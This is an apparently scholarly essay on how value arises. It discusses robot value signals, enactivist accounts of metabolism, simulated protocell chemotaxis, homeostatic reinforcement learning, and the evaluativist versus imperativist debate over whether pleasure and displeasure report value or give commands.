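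Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, object that the criteria for "going well" must be set before the robot acts. The rest of the controller follows the value signal and can't correct it. Such a system can handle only situations that someone foresaw and can't produce a new value. A robot's value system therefore contains its designer's judgement of what is good, even if that judgement looks from the outside like the robot's own.

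Their experiment shows how such a signal can go wrong. They used simulated evolution to produce a two-wheeled robot that drove toward lights and continuously estimated its own performance, measured by its distance from the light. It had a light sensor on each side, which registered only whether a light was in view. In the robot they analysed, the estimate was about 0.8 when only the left sensor detected light, 0.5 when both did, and close to zero otherwise. The estimate followed the true distance closely because of the way the robot moved, even though these rules look senseless. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light, drove forward with the light moving in and out of the right sensor's view, and then circled with the light on its left.

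Rohde and Di Paolo then let the estimate guide learning. They kept any change to the connections between sensors and motors that raised the estimate, whether or not it brought the robot closer to the light. After 50 generations the robot was avoiding lights, because the estimate had only ever rewarded light on the left and none on the right. Other value systems might do better, since this was one very simple robot whose estimate had evolved without any part in controlling its behaviour. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that a designer can hold a robot's task steady enough for the estimate to keep its meaning, but the light would still not benefit the robot.

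### What an organism has at stake

Di Paolo is one of the enactivists, a group of philosophers and scientists who look for the missing standard in metabolism. They start from the idea of "autopoiesis", the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's name for the continual self-production of a living cell. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* explains that a cell's chemical network makes the molecules that form both the network and the membrane around it. To keep this up, the cell has to take in matter and energy and get rid of waste, and these needs make some of the chemicals around it food.

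*Psychosomatic medicine and the philosophy of life* makes the bolder claim that an organism's metabolism now is "for the sake of" its existence later, and that the organism thereby posits its own continuation as a good. On this account, value was part of life long before people existed to make judgments.

Autopoiesis alone can't supply a scale of better and worse, because a cell either keeps producing itself or doesn't. According to *An enactive account of placebo effects*, this is why Di Paolo and others add "adaptivity", an organism's capacity to regulate its relation to its surroundings in ways that help it survive. An organism does better as it moves away from the limits beyond which it would die. The usual example is a bacterium in a sugar gradient.

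This explains why sugar would be good even for the swamp bacterium, which has no ancestors but would still die without energy. A newly synthesised poison is likewise bad for an ordinary bacterium even if none of its ancestors encountered it.

### A simulated cell steered by its metabolism

*E. coli* fits this view poorly. Since Julius Adler's experiments in the 1960s, most biologists have held that its receptors steer it regardless of how a chemical affects its metabolism. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) asked how much a cell could do if it had no receptors and its metabolism controlled its movement directly.

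They reduced metabolism to one self-promoting reaction:

energy source + raw material → catalyst + low-energy waste

The catalyst speeds up the reaction that makes it, but it also breaks down steadily, so the reaction dies away if either ingredient runs short. The simulated cell swims in straight lines by default, and at each step its chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst inside it. A starved cell keeps travelling, while a well-fed one tumbles so often that it stays where it is. Egbert and colleagues call this "selective stopping". It is cruder than the method *E. coli* uses to climb a gradient, because the cell needs no memory and makes no comparison over time.

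They released 100 of these cells at a time into a square area. When both ingredients were most concentrated in one place, the cells gathered there. When a second, equally usable pair of ingredients was available everywhere, the cells stopped gathering, because they had enough to keep tumbling wherever they were. In another run, the two pairs were in different corners and cells collected in both. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that destroyed one ingredient of one pair. The cells drifted out of that corner and kept collecting in the other. Cells in uniformly rich surroundings also moved away from a patch of this poison, although they could detect it only through its effect on their metabolism.

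What attracted a cell could also depend on where it had been. In one run, the food on the right of the area was useless without an ingredient found only in a strip on the left. The food attracted only the cells that had first wandered through the strip.

In the last experiment, one ingredient became more concentrated along one side of the square and the other along the adjacent side, with a patch of poison between. The 5,000 cells gathered where the combined effect of both ingredients and the poison let the reaction run well enough, not at the peak of either ingredient or where the two together were most plentiful. Egbert and colleagues suggest a harder case, in which two chemicals are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell steered by its metabolism would approach the mixture and avoid each chemical alone, whereas a cell with receptors would have to evolve special machinery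 to do the same.

Several of these results match findings in real bacteria, especially the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*. It ignores chemicals that resemble its food but can't nourish it, and it is no longer attracted to a food once experimenters stop it from digesting that food. Even *E. coli* is somewhat sensitive to its own metabolism. *Grounding cognition* notes that it has a receptor, Aer, that responds to the energy available inside the cell. Fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism, also acts directly on its flagellar motors and makes tumbling more likely. Egbert and colleagues think fumarate might play the role of their catalyst, though nobody had tested this when they wrote.

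The matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers set the energies of the reactions by hand, partly so that the model would show these effects. The model does prove, as they claim, that so simple a metabolism can suffice. It also has an advantage over the historical accounts of meaning, which could settle what a bacterium's signal means only by excluding benefit from its content. In the model, the catalyst controls movement and is also part of what the cell has to maintain. The cell responds to benefit directly, without a receptor, so a chemical that merely resembles food cannot trigger the cell's response to food.

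Yet metabolism doesn't determine which way the cell should go. Suppose Egbert and colleagues had made tumbling more likely when the catalyst was scarce. The reaction and the food the cell needs would be the same, but the cell would swim through places rich in food and come to rest in barren ones. The designers supplied the useful link between catalyst and tumbling, and in a real bacterium selection would presumably supply it. The cell also responds only to the current state of its metabolism. A chemical that sped up the reaction for an hour and then destroyed the cell would attract it. Because swimming uses none of the simulated cell's resources, the cell would keep moving even when almost no catalyst was left.

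In a follow-up, *Behavioral metabolution*, the same three researchers studied what happens when such a cell meets a compound that opens up a new metabolic pathway. If the compound helps, the cell stays near it at once, without first having to evolve a receptor for it. They call this an "in-the-moment, intrinsic evaluation" of a new situation. This behaviour could also affect later evolution, because cells that stay near a compound are more likely to keep the pathway that uses it.

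Later simulations combined the two kinds of control using only a simple switch between them. Basic cells that responded only to their surroundings failed to prolong their survival in some situations, as did those that responded only to their metabolism. A real cell might need both kinds of control because a metabolic response begins only once a chemical has started to help or harm the cell, while a receptor can respond before then.

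### Valence in every organism

Lyon and Kuchling (2021), in *Valuing what happens*, argue that biologists should look for valence in any organism, even those without nerves. They add that life would soon end without the ability to tell advantage from harm. Many theories treat emotion as the body's way of making an organism secure its own survival, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traced the link between emotion and the regulation of the body back to single cells about twenty years before their paper. Yet emotion researchers still argue about animals with brains and hardly consider anything simpler. Lyon and Kuchling think this deprives these researchers of the method that has worked best elsewhere in biology.

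In *Basal cognition*, Lyon and Cheng (2023) describe the method of finding the simplest instance of a capacity, working out its principles, and testing them on more complex organisms. They expect this to succeed because evolution tends to keep components that work. Their definition of cognition already includes "valuing" features of the environment, so every organism values things by definition.

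This is a reasonable research programme, and chemotaxis is a good example of what it can achieve. The argument from survival is harder to assess. Bacteria in a well-stirred flask can live without approaching or avoiding anything, so telling advantage from harm must include internal regulation, such as switching enzymes on and off. On that reading, the claim is probably true of all life, but "valuing" then covers much ordinary biochemistry. The claim also does not settle whether an organism feels anything. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, approach and avoidance can help to reveal what an animal values, but whether the states behind them are conscious depends partly on one's theory of consciousness.

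### Reward as a return to a set point

Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns to collect reward but usually leaves open why anything is rewarding. Behaviourists sometimes defined reward as whatever animals seek, then said that animals seek things because they are rewarding, which is circular. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, avoid this circularity by defining reward in terms of homeostasis. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within narrow bounds.

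They describe an animal's internal state as a list of levels, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with an ideal value, or set point, h*. Drive is a measure of how far the animal is from all its set points:

D = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive grows. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces drive, D(before) − D(after).

Take a single level with a set point of 10, and let drive be the squared distance from it (n = 2 and m = 1). The same meal, which raises the level by 2, then has a different value at each starting point:

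| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungry animal, and eating past the set point is punishing. The formula also makes the animal cautious. At level 6, a certain meal of 2 gives a reward of 12. An even chance of a meal of 4 or nothing gives a reward of 16 or 0, which averages only 8, even though the expected amount of food is the same.

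One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose drive is ordinary straight-line distance (n = m = 2) and an animal is 4 units short of water. If it lacks nothing else, drinking 4 units reduces its drive from 4 to 0, a reward of 4. If it is also 3 units short of food, the same drink reduces its drive from 5 to 3, a reward of only 2. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

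Their main theorem says that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. Over an unlimited run, the intermediate terms combine to give:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

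The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can earn more reward only by reducing the later deviations. If γ were 1, the total reward would depend only on where a path began and ended. An animal that went from 6 to 8 and then to 10 would earn 12 + 4 = 16. One that sank from 6 to 2 before reaching 10 would also earn −48 + 64 = 16, despite coming much closer to starvation. With γ = 0.9, the first path earns 15.6 and the second earns 9.6.

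This improves on the drive-reduction theory that the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s, which couldn't explain why animals sometimes disturb a healthy state on purpose. In one experiment, animals received ethanol every day after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because a small early deviation prevented a larger one later.

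The model also allows an animal to misjudge what will help it. In another experiment, thirsty animals worked for water by mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, even though both relieve thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste provides a quick estimate of how much an outcome will reduce drive. Saccharin has no calories, so its sweetness makes that estimate too high. To explain overeating, they add a bonus, T, for very palatable food, regardless of need. With T = 5, the meal that takes the level from 10 to 12 gives a reward of 1 instead of −4, and the animal goes on eating. The fall in drive is then only part of what motivates the animal, so even in this model a meal can be rewarding without helping the animal maintain itself.

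### Organisms that die to reproduce

Pacific salmon stop feeding when they return to fresh water, use up their bodies swimming upstream, spawn and die. A starving *Bacillus subtilis* cell can divide unequally, build its smaller part into a tough spore and then burst to release it. If staying alive sets the standard, both organisms do something very bad for themselves. Yet these behaviours are among the most elaborate things they do, and selection favoured both.

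Homeostatic learning can explain why an animal accepts a temporary departure from its normal internal state. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fever, in which the body departs from its normal temperature and so helps to restore its other levels. But a salmon never recovers from spawning, so no later benefit to its own body makes up for the harm.

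A defender could accept that spawning is bad for the salmon and good for its offspring, since people make the same distinction when a parent dies saving a child. This seems right, but the defender then has to give up the claim that self-maintenance explains all evolved approach behaviour, because the salmon swims to the place where it will spawn and die as reliably as *E. coli* swims toward serine.

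Another reply is that more than the individual organism's life has to continue. Lyon and Cheng list reproduction among an organism's existential needs, alongside survival and growth. Their list covers the salmon, but the need to stay alive can't explain why reproduction is on it. A defender might answer that the self-maintaining system is the lineage, of which each salmon is a temporary part. But a lineage has no metabolism or membrane, and it continues because its members leave descendants. This brings the view close to the historical account it was meant to replace.

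### Where the set points come from

Yoshida and colleagues propose homeostatic learning as a way for a machine to meet several needs without a reward system outside its body. But a designer still has to decide which levels the machine monitors, what their set points are and how steeply drive rises as a level moves away from its set point. Setting a robot's ideal battery charge at 80 percent is a judgement about what is good for the robot, or for its owner. Rohde and Di Paolo's complaint about value systems applies to that judgement too.

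For animals, Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points, along with n and m, as quantities that evolution adjusts. On their account, the more often a species is in a given internal state once evolution has settled down, the lower the drive in that state. If the standard comes from evolution, it depends on ancestry after all. The usual state would also be the ideal one, but a species could spend many generations slightly short of some nutrient.

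The best reply is that the body's limits don't depend on where its set points came from. Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal whose temperature passes 45°C can't return to normal. Evolution explains why the animal has this kind of body, but the heat kills it because of the present state of its proteins. A set point can therefore be wrong. For example, an animal that evolved among frequent famines but now has plenty of food may maintain a level of fat that shortens its life. This reply keeps the view independent of evolutionary history, but only by making survival the standard and treating set points as estimates of what survival requires. The movable set points that Yoshida and colleagues allow for would also need checking against survival.

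Some biologists doubt that bodies contain set points. They think a stable weight, for example, is only a "settling point" where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can rewrite such a system as if it had a drive that is lowest at the point of balance. The mathematics may be sound, but a marble in a bowl also settles where a suitable energy function is lowest, and no one thinks the bottom of the bowl is good for the marble. Describing a system this way therefore doesn't show that its point of balance is good for it.

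### A standard or only a process

Defenders would say that where the marble stops is neither good nor bad for it, because it remains a marble either way. A candle flame is a harder case. It needs fuel and oxygen, its heat vaporises the wax it burns, and it ceases to exist if the burning stops. On this view, wind could be bad for a flame in the same sense that starvation is bad for a cell.

Enactivists can point out that adaptivity adds regulation. A flame doesn't alter its behaviour when its fuel runs low. A thermostat regulates something, but its own existence doesn't depend on the temperature of the room. A bacterium would fall apart without energy, and it has mechanisms that change what it does in response to its condition. *Grounding cognition* describes these as control mechanisms within a system that builds and powers them. This does separate organisms from the other two, and it explains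 why talk of health and harm comes naturally for organisms but not for flames or thermostats.

Regulated self-maintenance is still a process, however, and can be described fully without the word "good". Egbert and colleagues say that self-promotion wasn't strictly necessary for the protocell's chemotaxis, and that a simpler reaction would have produced much of the same behaviour. The self-maintaining version differs in what happens when resources run out, but that difference is also a fact about its chemistry. When *Psychosomatic medicine and the philosophy of life* says that an organism "posits" its continuation as good, the verb suggests a judgement, but the evidence shows only that metabolism tends to continue.

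A defender can answer that no judgement is needed, because "better" may just mean "further from the point of breakdown". That would be a real, measurable relation between an organism and its surroundings, and it explains why the same chemical can be good for one cell and bad for another. It also implies that sugar that feeds a tumour cell is good for the cell even if it hastens the patient's death. The cell and the patient are both self-maintaining systems, each with its own standard, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the patient's.

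The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem limited the idea to one kind of value, which makes this easier to accept. According to *Values in evolutionary biology*, he held that all living things, from amoebas to people, share "vital values", while human beings also have technical, scientific, aesthetic and moral ones. A doctor treating the tumour can then recognise what is good for its cells without feeling inclined to provide it. Canguilhem also observed that usefulness is only the value something has as a means to an end. Sugar is useful to a bacterium because it helps the bacterium stay alive, but that doesn't explain why staying alive is worthwhile, or why anyone else should care whether the bacterium survives.

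## Whether pleasure and displeasure report value or give commands

Sugar helps keep both bacteria and people alive, but people usually enjoy it too. The pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is called its valence, and philosophers have two general theories of valence. Evaluativists hold that the pleasure of eating a cake represents the cake as good. Imperativists hold that the pleasure is a command to get more of something, either the cake or the experience of eating it. The difference matters for the concept of good because a representation of goodness can be true or false, while a command can only be obeyed or disobeyed.

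### A common scale for choosing and learning

Philosophers first developed evaluativism as a theory of what makes pain unpleasant. Peter Carruthers extended it to every pleasure, emotion, mood and felt desire. In *Valence and Value* (Carruthers, 2018), he argued against the rival idea that pleasantness is just a felt quality of experience. Carruthers (2024) describes pleasure and displeasure as "perception-like representations of value". He compares evaluativism with imperativism in detail in *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023).

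Carruthers begins with what psychologists know about such states. When a hiker meets a grizzly bear, her fear starts with an appraisal, a fast and often unconscious assessment of what the bear means for her. The appraisal speeds up her heart, produces an urge to run or freeze, and makes the situation feel bad. The urge and the bad feeling have the same cause, and at first neither depends on the other. He uses "valence" only for the bad feeling, though he thinks a state can have valence without being conscious.

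Valence helps people choose. Someone who can't decide between a film and a restaurant can imagine each evening, notice which prospect feels better and pick that one. This works for such different options because both feelings lie on a common scale. Carruthers prefers "scale" to the more usual "common currency" because largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence. People can weigh a pleasure against a pain, but he doesn't think the two lie on a single line with a neutral point in the middle.

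Valence also changes what an animal expects. If an apple tastes worse than expected, the animal lowers the value it has stored for apples. A simple version of the rule is

new value = old value + rate × (valence felt − old value).

If the stored value is 6, the felt valence is 4 and the rate is ¼, the new value is 5.5. Carruthers thinks that every organism capable of this kind of learning has valence, including snails. *E. coli* adapts to a concentration of serine, but its four-second comparison doesn't store a value for serine that experience could revise, so by this standard it probably has no valence.

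Not everyone accepts that a single scale underlies all this. Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, objects that people also choose on the basis of plans, commitments and beliefs about what is right, whatever they feel about the options. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a 2026 conference abstract, cites evidence that most of the brain activity associated with pleasant and unpleasant tastes differs from that associated with pleasant and unpleasant sights. The shared activity overlaps with the regions that compare options, so the abstract proposes that feelings are distinct from the values used in choice. If so, evaluativism could be true of the values but not of the feelings. Carruthers and his main opponents nevertheless agree that valence is one thing, and they have some evidence for this. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, notes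 that paracetamol dulls physical pain, the pain of social rejection and even pleasure.

### The argument that valence represents adaptive value

Carruthers means goodness in the sense of adaptive value, or benefit. He starts with things that animals find rewarding or punishing without learning to, such as food when they are hungry, injury, nausea and, in humans, signs of admiration or contempt. Natural selection fixed the value of these things because they affected whether the animals' ancestors survived and reproduced. Other things acquire value by predicting them. For example, someone who is violently sick the morning after eating a chicken salad may be repelled by chicken for weeks, even if the chicken was harmless. Positive valence therefore usually occurs when a thing has more adaptive value than disvalue, and negative valence when the reverse is true.

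Valence guides choice and learning because it carried information about adaptive value, so choosing the option that felt best helped animals. According to Carruthers, any plausible informational or teleosemantic theory implies that a signal represents whatever information explains its role in this way, so valence represents adaptive value. He adds that people treat valence as a representation of value when they judge that a cake would be good or exclaim that a bear is bad.

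This conclusion is surprising because teleosemanticists could give the frog's signal a definite meaning only by excluding benefit from it. But the frog's signal serves only to catch prey, whereas valence responds to food, warmth, injury and praise, and lets the animal compare them. These have little in common except that each affects how well the animal does. A defender can therefore say that the specific job of valence is to compare benefits, so benefit is part of its meaning as well as the reason it has one.

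The weak point is the step from responding to things that have adaptive value to representing them as having it. Kauppinen points out that an experience might reliably occur with what is good for an animal without making anything appear good. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones similarly argue in *Do Emotions Represent Values?* that anyone who thinks emotions attribute value to things must show that we can't explain what emotions do without supposing that they represent value. The best evidence that this is true of valence is the learning rule, which needs a quantity that can go up and down. An amount of benefit can do so, unlike a mere list of foods, dangers and compliments. Imperativists can reply that the strength of a command also goes up and down, and that the arithmetic for the apple is the same if 6 and 4 measure how strongly the animal is commanded to seek more.

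### A sense of value before the concept of good

Carruthers thinks a creature can have an impression that one thing is better than another without having the concepts "good" or "better", which snails presumably lack. He compares this to the sense of number. Many animals, and newborn babies, can perceive that one group has more members than another, although they have no concept of "more" or of any number. Philosophers call this kind of representation nonconceptual.

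Carruthers counts Tom Cochrane as another evaluativist, but Cochrane gives action a larger role. *2. Valent Representation*, on The Brains Blog, describes a creature with a heat detector. As the heat rises, the detector becomes more active and makes the creature back away. The creature cools, and the detector's activity falls. A fall in food can likewise activate a detector that makes the creature feed until it has enough. Cochrane thinks that a single state in such a loop describes the creature's situation, directs its response and evaluates what it responds to, and that these roles separate only in more sophisticated minds. A thermostat has the same kind of loop, but his definition applies only to living creatures.

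In this example, nothing marks the heat as bad apart from the creature's tendency to reduce it. The evaluation is the direction of the response, which is close to the imperativist view. Cochrane developed his loops from Millikan's idea of a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both reports and commands, and Carruthers accepts that valence might be one of these. He thinks imperativists must then show why the command is needed as well as the report.

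### Commands about the world and commands about experience

In Manolo Martínez's version of imperativism, the commands are about the world. On his view, the content of the pleasure of eating an apple is roughly "get more of this apple", and that of the unpleasantness of a backache is "get less of this damage in the back". This directly explains why people who enjoy an apple tend to take another bite.

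Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward argue instead that each command is about the experience that contains it, so they call their view reflexive imperativism. On this view, a pleasant experience has the content "more of me" and an unpleasant one "less of me". Barlassina explains that "me" refers to a type of experience, so someone can satisfy "more of me" by having another experience of the same type. The command doesn't specify how to do this, so the person's decision-making system has to find a way. It may work out that the way to get more of the taste of a biscuit is to eat more of the biscuit.

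The main reason for this change is that people often try to get rid of a feeling rather than its cause. Barlassina's *Valence* gives the example of someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps down milk, knowing that the pepper has done no damage. If the burning feeling meant only "there is bad damage in my mouth" or "get less of this damage", this knowledge should have removed the reason to drink. An evaluativist could compare the burning to an optical illusion, which persists even when we know it is false. But people usually stop acting on an illusion once they know about it, whereas the person with the burning mouth keeps drinking.

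Kauppinen doubts that unpleasant feelings are generally commands to get rid of those same feelings. Grief makes people want the dead person back, but doesn't by itself make them want a pill that would end the grief. Fear of a bear makes people want to get away from the bear, even if a tranquilliser is available. He therefore returns to commands about the world, with two additions. An unpleasant experience must represent a situation that bears on something the person already cares about, and the command to prevent such situations gets its authority from that concern. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by certain kinds of brain damage, report feeling pain but don't mind it or try to avoid injury. Like others, Kauppinen explains this by a lack of concern for the body, which on his view leaves the command without authority. To explain why people take painkillers, he says that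 most people also care about not having unpleasant experiences, so they are displeased about being in pain as well as about the injury.

Carruthers argues that if valence underlies all decisions, as some believe, the reflexive view implies that people make every decision to secure experiences for themselves. That would make it hard to explain why anyone dies for a revolution. Barlassina replies that people who make such sacrifices often feel at one with their group, so they can imagine enjoying its victory after their own deaths. Studies of religious fundamentalists, insurgents and tribal warriors support the claim about group feeling. But they don't show that imagined pleasure motivates these people, and caring about the group itself would explain the same sacrifices.

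It is also unclear why evolution would produce creatures that seek experiences. Selection favours an animal for what it does, and a good feeling is only a rough guide to a good result. Barlassina answers that evolution modifies what is already there, and that people already thought about the future by simulating experiences. This might explain how human planning works, but not why animals have pleasant and unpleasant experiences at all, a question that Barlassina admits is puzzling in the essay on valence. Carruthers can answer it more easily, because valence would help any animal that used it to track benefit.

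### How much a feeling reveals about the world and about action

In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) set aside their disagreement about what the commands are directed at and argue that any version of imperativism is better than evaluativism. Like the signalling game, their argument starts with a sender, a signal and a receiver, and they propose two ways to tell whether the signal is a report or a command.

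Under their informational asymmetry principle, a signal is indicative if it carries more information about the world than about behaviour, imperative if it carries more about behaviour, and both if the amounts are equal. Seeing a tree, for example, gives you a lot of information about the tree and little about what you will do next. Under the processing stage principle, signals that occur nearer the senses are more likely to be reports, and those nearer the muscles are more likely to be commands. Martínez and Barlassina treat both principles as useful but fallible evidence, not as definitions.

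Their main example is a 1976 study by G. D. Mower, who asked people at different body temperatures to judge how pleasant warm and cool stimuli felt. People who were cold found warm stimuli pleasant and cool ones unpleasant, while people who were hot found the reverse. Knowing only that someone found a stimulus pleasant would therefore tell you almost nothing about the temperature of the stimulus or the person. The title of Mower's paper reports that the perceived intensity of the stimuli did not depend on internal body temperature. Martínez and Barlassina cite other studies showing that thermal comfort strongly affects what people do. They conclude that thermal comfort is much more informative about behaviour than about the world, and so has imperative content.

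Suppose, as a simplification, that a person's body and surroundings are each equally likely to be hot or cold, independently of each other. Hot surroundings feel pleasant when the body is cold, and cold surroundings feel pleasant when it is hot. The person stays where it is pleasant and leaves where it isn't.

| Body | Surroundings | Feeling | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Hot | Pleasant | Stay |
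| Hot | Cold | Pleasant | Stay |
| Cold | Cold | Unpleasant | Leave |
| Hot | Hot | Unpleasant | Leave |

The probability that the body is cold is ½ before the person feels anything, and it is still ½ once we know the feeling is pleasant. On Skyrms's measure, the feeling therefore carries log₂(½/½) = 0 bits about the body, and likewise 0 bits about the surroundings. But a pleasant feeling rules out two of the four combinations of body and surroundings and raises the probability of each of the others from ¼ to ½, so it carries log₂(½/¼) = 1 bit about the combination. It also carries 1 bit about the action, since the probability of staying rises from ½ to 1.

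An imperativist would emphasise the two zeros and the 1 bit about the action. An evaluativist would compare that bit with the 1 bit about the pair. These amounts are equal, so by Martínez and Barlassina's principle the feeling is both a report and a command. An imperativist could still point out that the feeling provides all the information there is about the action, which is 1 bit, but only half of the 2 bits about the pair. However, that half is the one that matters to an evaluativist, because it is about whether the surroundings suit the body.

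The zeros also depend on what else the person's decision-making system can detect. Martínez and Barlassina say the relevant uncertainty is the uncertainty of the mechanism that uses the feeling, given its other information. If that mechanism already registers that the body is hot, a pleasant feeling implies that the surroundings are cold, so the feeling carries 1 bit about them instead of none.

The perfect link with action is just as fragile. Suppose people stay in an unpleasant place a quarter of the time, perhaps because they work there. Averaged over both feelings, valence then carries only about 0.55 bits of information about what they do, but still 1 bit about the pair. Under the principle, the feeling would now be more of a report than a command, although the feeling itself hasn't changed. Imperativists can fairly say that a command remains a command when someone has stronger reasons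 to disobey it. But then correlation with behaviour can't be what makes a feeling a command.

### Whether suitability is one property or two

Martínez and Barlassina anticipate that evaluativists will appeal to the combination of body temperature and surrounding temperature. They object that the property pleasure would then report is "glaringly disjunctive", since it is either a cold body in hot surroundings or a hot body in cold ones. They argue that disconnected alternatives make poor scientific explanations, and that cognition usually finds unity in varied information. The command "More of this" has a unified content by comparison.

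Yet the two pleasant combinations share a property, since both bring the body closer to its normal temperature. In *Sensory pleasure*, the physiologist Cabanac (1979) reviewed the same effect in temperature and other senses, and concluded that pleasure is a sign that a stimulus is useful to the body. The brain judges usefulness against a set point, such as normal body temperature. Suppose the body is 1 degree above or below normal, and the surroundings warm or cool it by half a degree. The distance from normal falls to half a degree in both pleasant combinations and rises to 1½ degrees in both unpleasant ones. "Closer to normal" is a single property, even though a hot body gets there by cooling and a cold one by warming.

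If the charge of disjunctiveness worked, it would apply to imperativism too. The command "leave" covers moving somewhere warmer when the body is cold and moving somewhere cooler when it is hot. If we count these as separate actions, we can't tell from an unpleasant feeling which one the person will take. Imperativists group the actions because they serve the same purpose, and evaluativists group the temperatures for the same reason.

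Benefit in general is harder to treat as a single quantity than temperature is. Food, warmth and admiration have no common set point, and they share only an effect on survival and reproduction, which an animal can't measure. Carruthers holds that valence represents that effect. Someone could accept Cabanac's account of temperature and still think that each need has its own representation, and that only the system that chooses between them puts them on one scale.

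The processing stage principle also supports imperativism less than it seems to. Thermal comfort arises after the brain combines information about the skin and the rest of the body. A doctor likewise combines many test results to reach a diagnosis. The diagnosis may reveal little about any one result and often leads straight to treatment, but it is still a report that can be false. Martínez and Barlassina accept that very abstract beliefs are also far from the senses, so their principle needs evidence that valence is close to action. Much of the evidence about the brain concerns this closeness.

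### Where the brain processes valence

Carruthers argues that if valence were the command "do something to get more of me", it should occur in or near the brain areas that prepare actions or maintain goals. These areas lie toward the outer upper surface of the frontal lobes. But positive valence mainly involves the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. Negative valence mainly involves the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. Neuroscientists generally think that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the value of outcomes, and that other regions combine this value with the likelihood of success and the effort required.

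Martínez and Barlassina reply that "get more of this" isn't a motor instruction, because it tells a person what to do but not how to do it. It isn't a goal either. An exhausted marathon runner has an unpleasant experience that commands them to stop, but they still intend to finish. This answers the argument from location, since such a command could occur almost anywhere between the senses and the muscles, but it also makes imperativism harder to test by looking at the brain.

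They also question what neuroscientists mean by "value". In models of decision-making, the numbers measure preferences. Their example is a choice between an apple and a glass of water:

| | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | +5 | −1 |
| Water | +1 | +10 |

The model predicts that a thirsty person will choose the water because 10 is more than −1. It works equally well whether 10 stands for how good the water is for that person or for how strongly the person is commanded to seek it. Martínez and Barlassina seem right about this, so the word "value" in the scientific literature is poor evidence for evaluativism. But they go too far when they conclude that neuroscientists have been studying commands all along. Some of these scientists define value using a measure of distance from a goal, and such a measure, unlike a command, can be true or false.

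### Horrible scenes and moods without objects

People often can't help looking at a gruesome accident, although they find it very unpleasant. Carruthers thinks this counts against reflexive imperativism. If the experience of seeing the accident had the content "less of me", people should look away, or never notice it at all. His own view easily explains why people look, because it is useful for an animal to know about very bad things as well as very good ones.

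The reflexive imperativist could reply using Carruthers's own distinction between urges and valence. An appraisal of danger might produce both an urge to look closely and an unpleasant feeling that pushes the other way, and many people do look at accidents through their fingers. This explains why they keep looking, but not why negative valence attracts attention, as Carruthers says it does. Imperativists who think the commands are about the world have less trouble here, since people need to know about such accidents to prevent or avoid them.

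Moods seem to cause trouble for evaluativism, the view that an experience is unpleasant because it represents something as bad. Barlassina imagines Jean-Paul, who wakes up miserable without knowing why. Nothing in his life seems bad to him and his misery isn't about anything, so evaluativism can't explain why it is unpleasant. Reflexive imperativism can, because it holds that the misery's only content is the command "less of me", where "me" is the misery itself.

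Carruthers replies that moods do affect how good or bad things seem. A depressed person looks at a blue sky or azaleas and feels nothing, then appraises that lack of feeling as bad. The tiredness that often accompanies depression seems bad too. This is plausible for many moods, although it isn't clear why Jean-Paul, who has just woken up, must already have noticed that things have stopped seeming good.

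Barlassina and Hayward also cited a real case that they saw as valence without an object. A stroke had left a man unable to feel ordinary pain in his left hand and arm, but he still had an unpleasant feeling when researchers stimulated the hand with a laser. Carruthers found that their quotation from the original report left out a phrase in which the patient located the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder". The case is therefore a poor example of valence without an object, since the man could feel, however vaguely, that something bad was happening in a particular part of his body.

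In some of Barlassina's other examples, a feeling seems to have the wrong valence for what it represents. A general and a saint are both proud of saving a village. Both represent their actions as good, but the saint's pride is unpleasant because she thinks she should be humble. In another example, Barlassina, full of anaesthetic, looks in a mirror and sees that a dentist has wrecked his mouth, but he doesn't care. Carruthers explains the first case by two appraisals, one of the saint's actions as good and another of her pride as a betrayal of what she stands for. In the second case, he says, the mouth looks damaged but doesn't seem bad in the relevant, nonconceptual way. Barlassina had already objected that if the saint's pride still represented her actions as good, she should feel some pleasure along with her shame. Carruthers's replies are coherent, but if an evaluativist can always add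 another appraisal, or deny that the relevant kind of badness is present, it becomes hard to say which feelings would count against the theory.

### How a report could lead to action

The oldest objection to evaluativism comes from David Hume's view that a belief about how things are doesn't move a person to act unless that person also wants something. Martínez and Barlassina apply this to the pleasure of drinking coffee. If the pleasure only reports that the coffee is good, the drinker needs some further attitude before taking another sip. On their view, a command can motivate the drinker without that further attitude.

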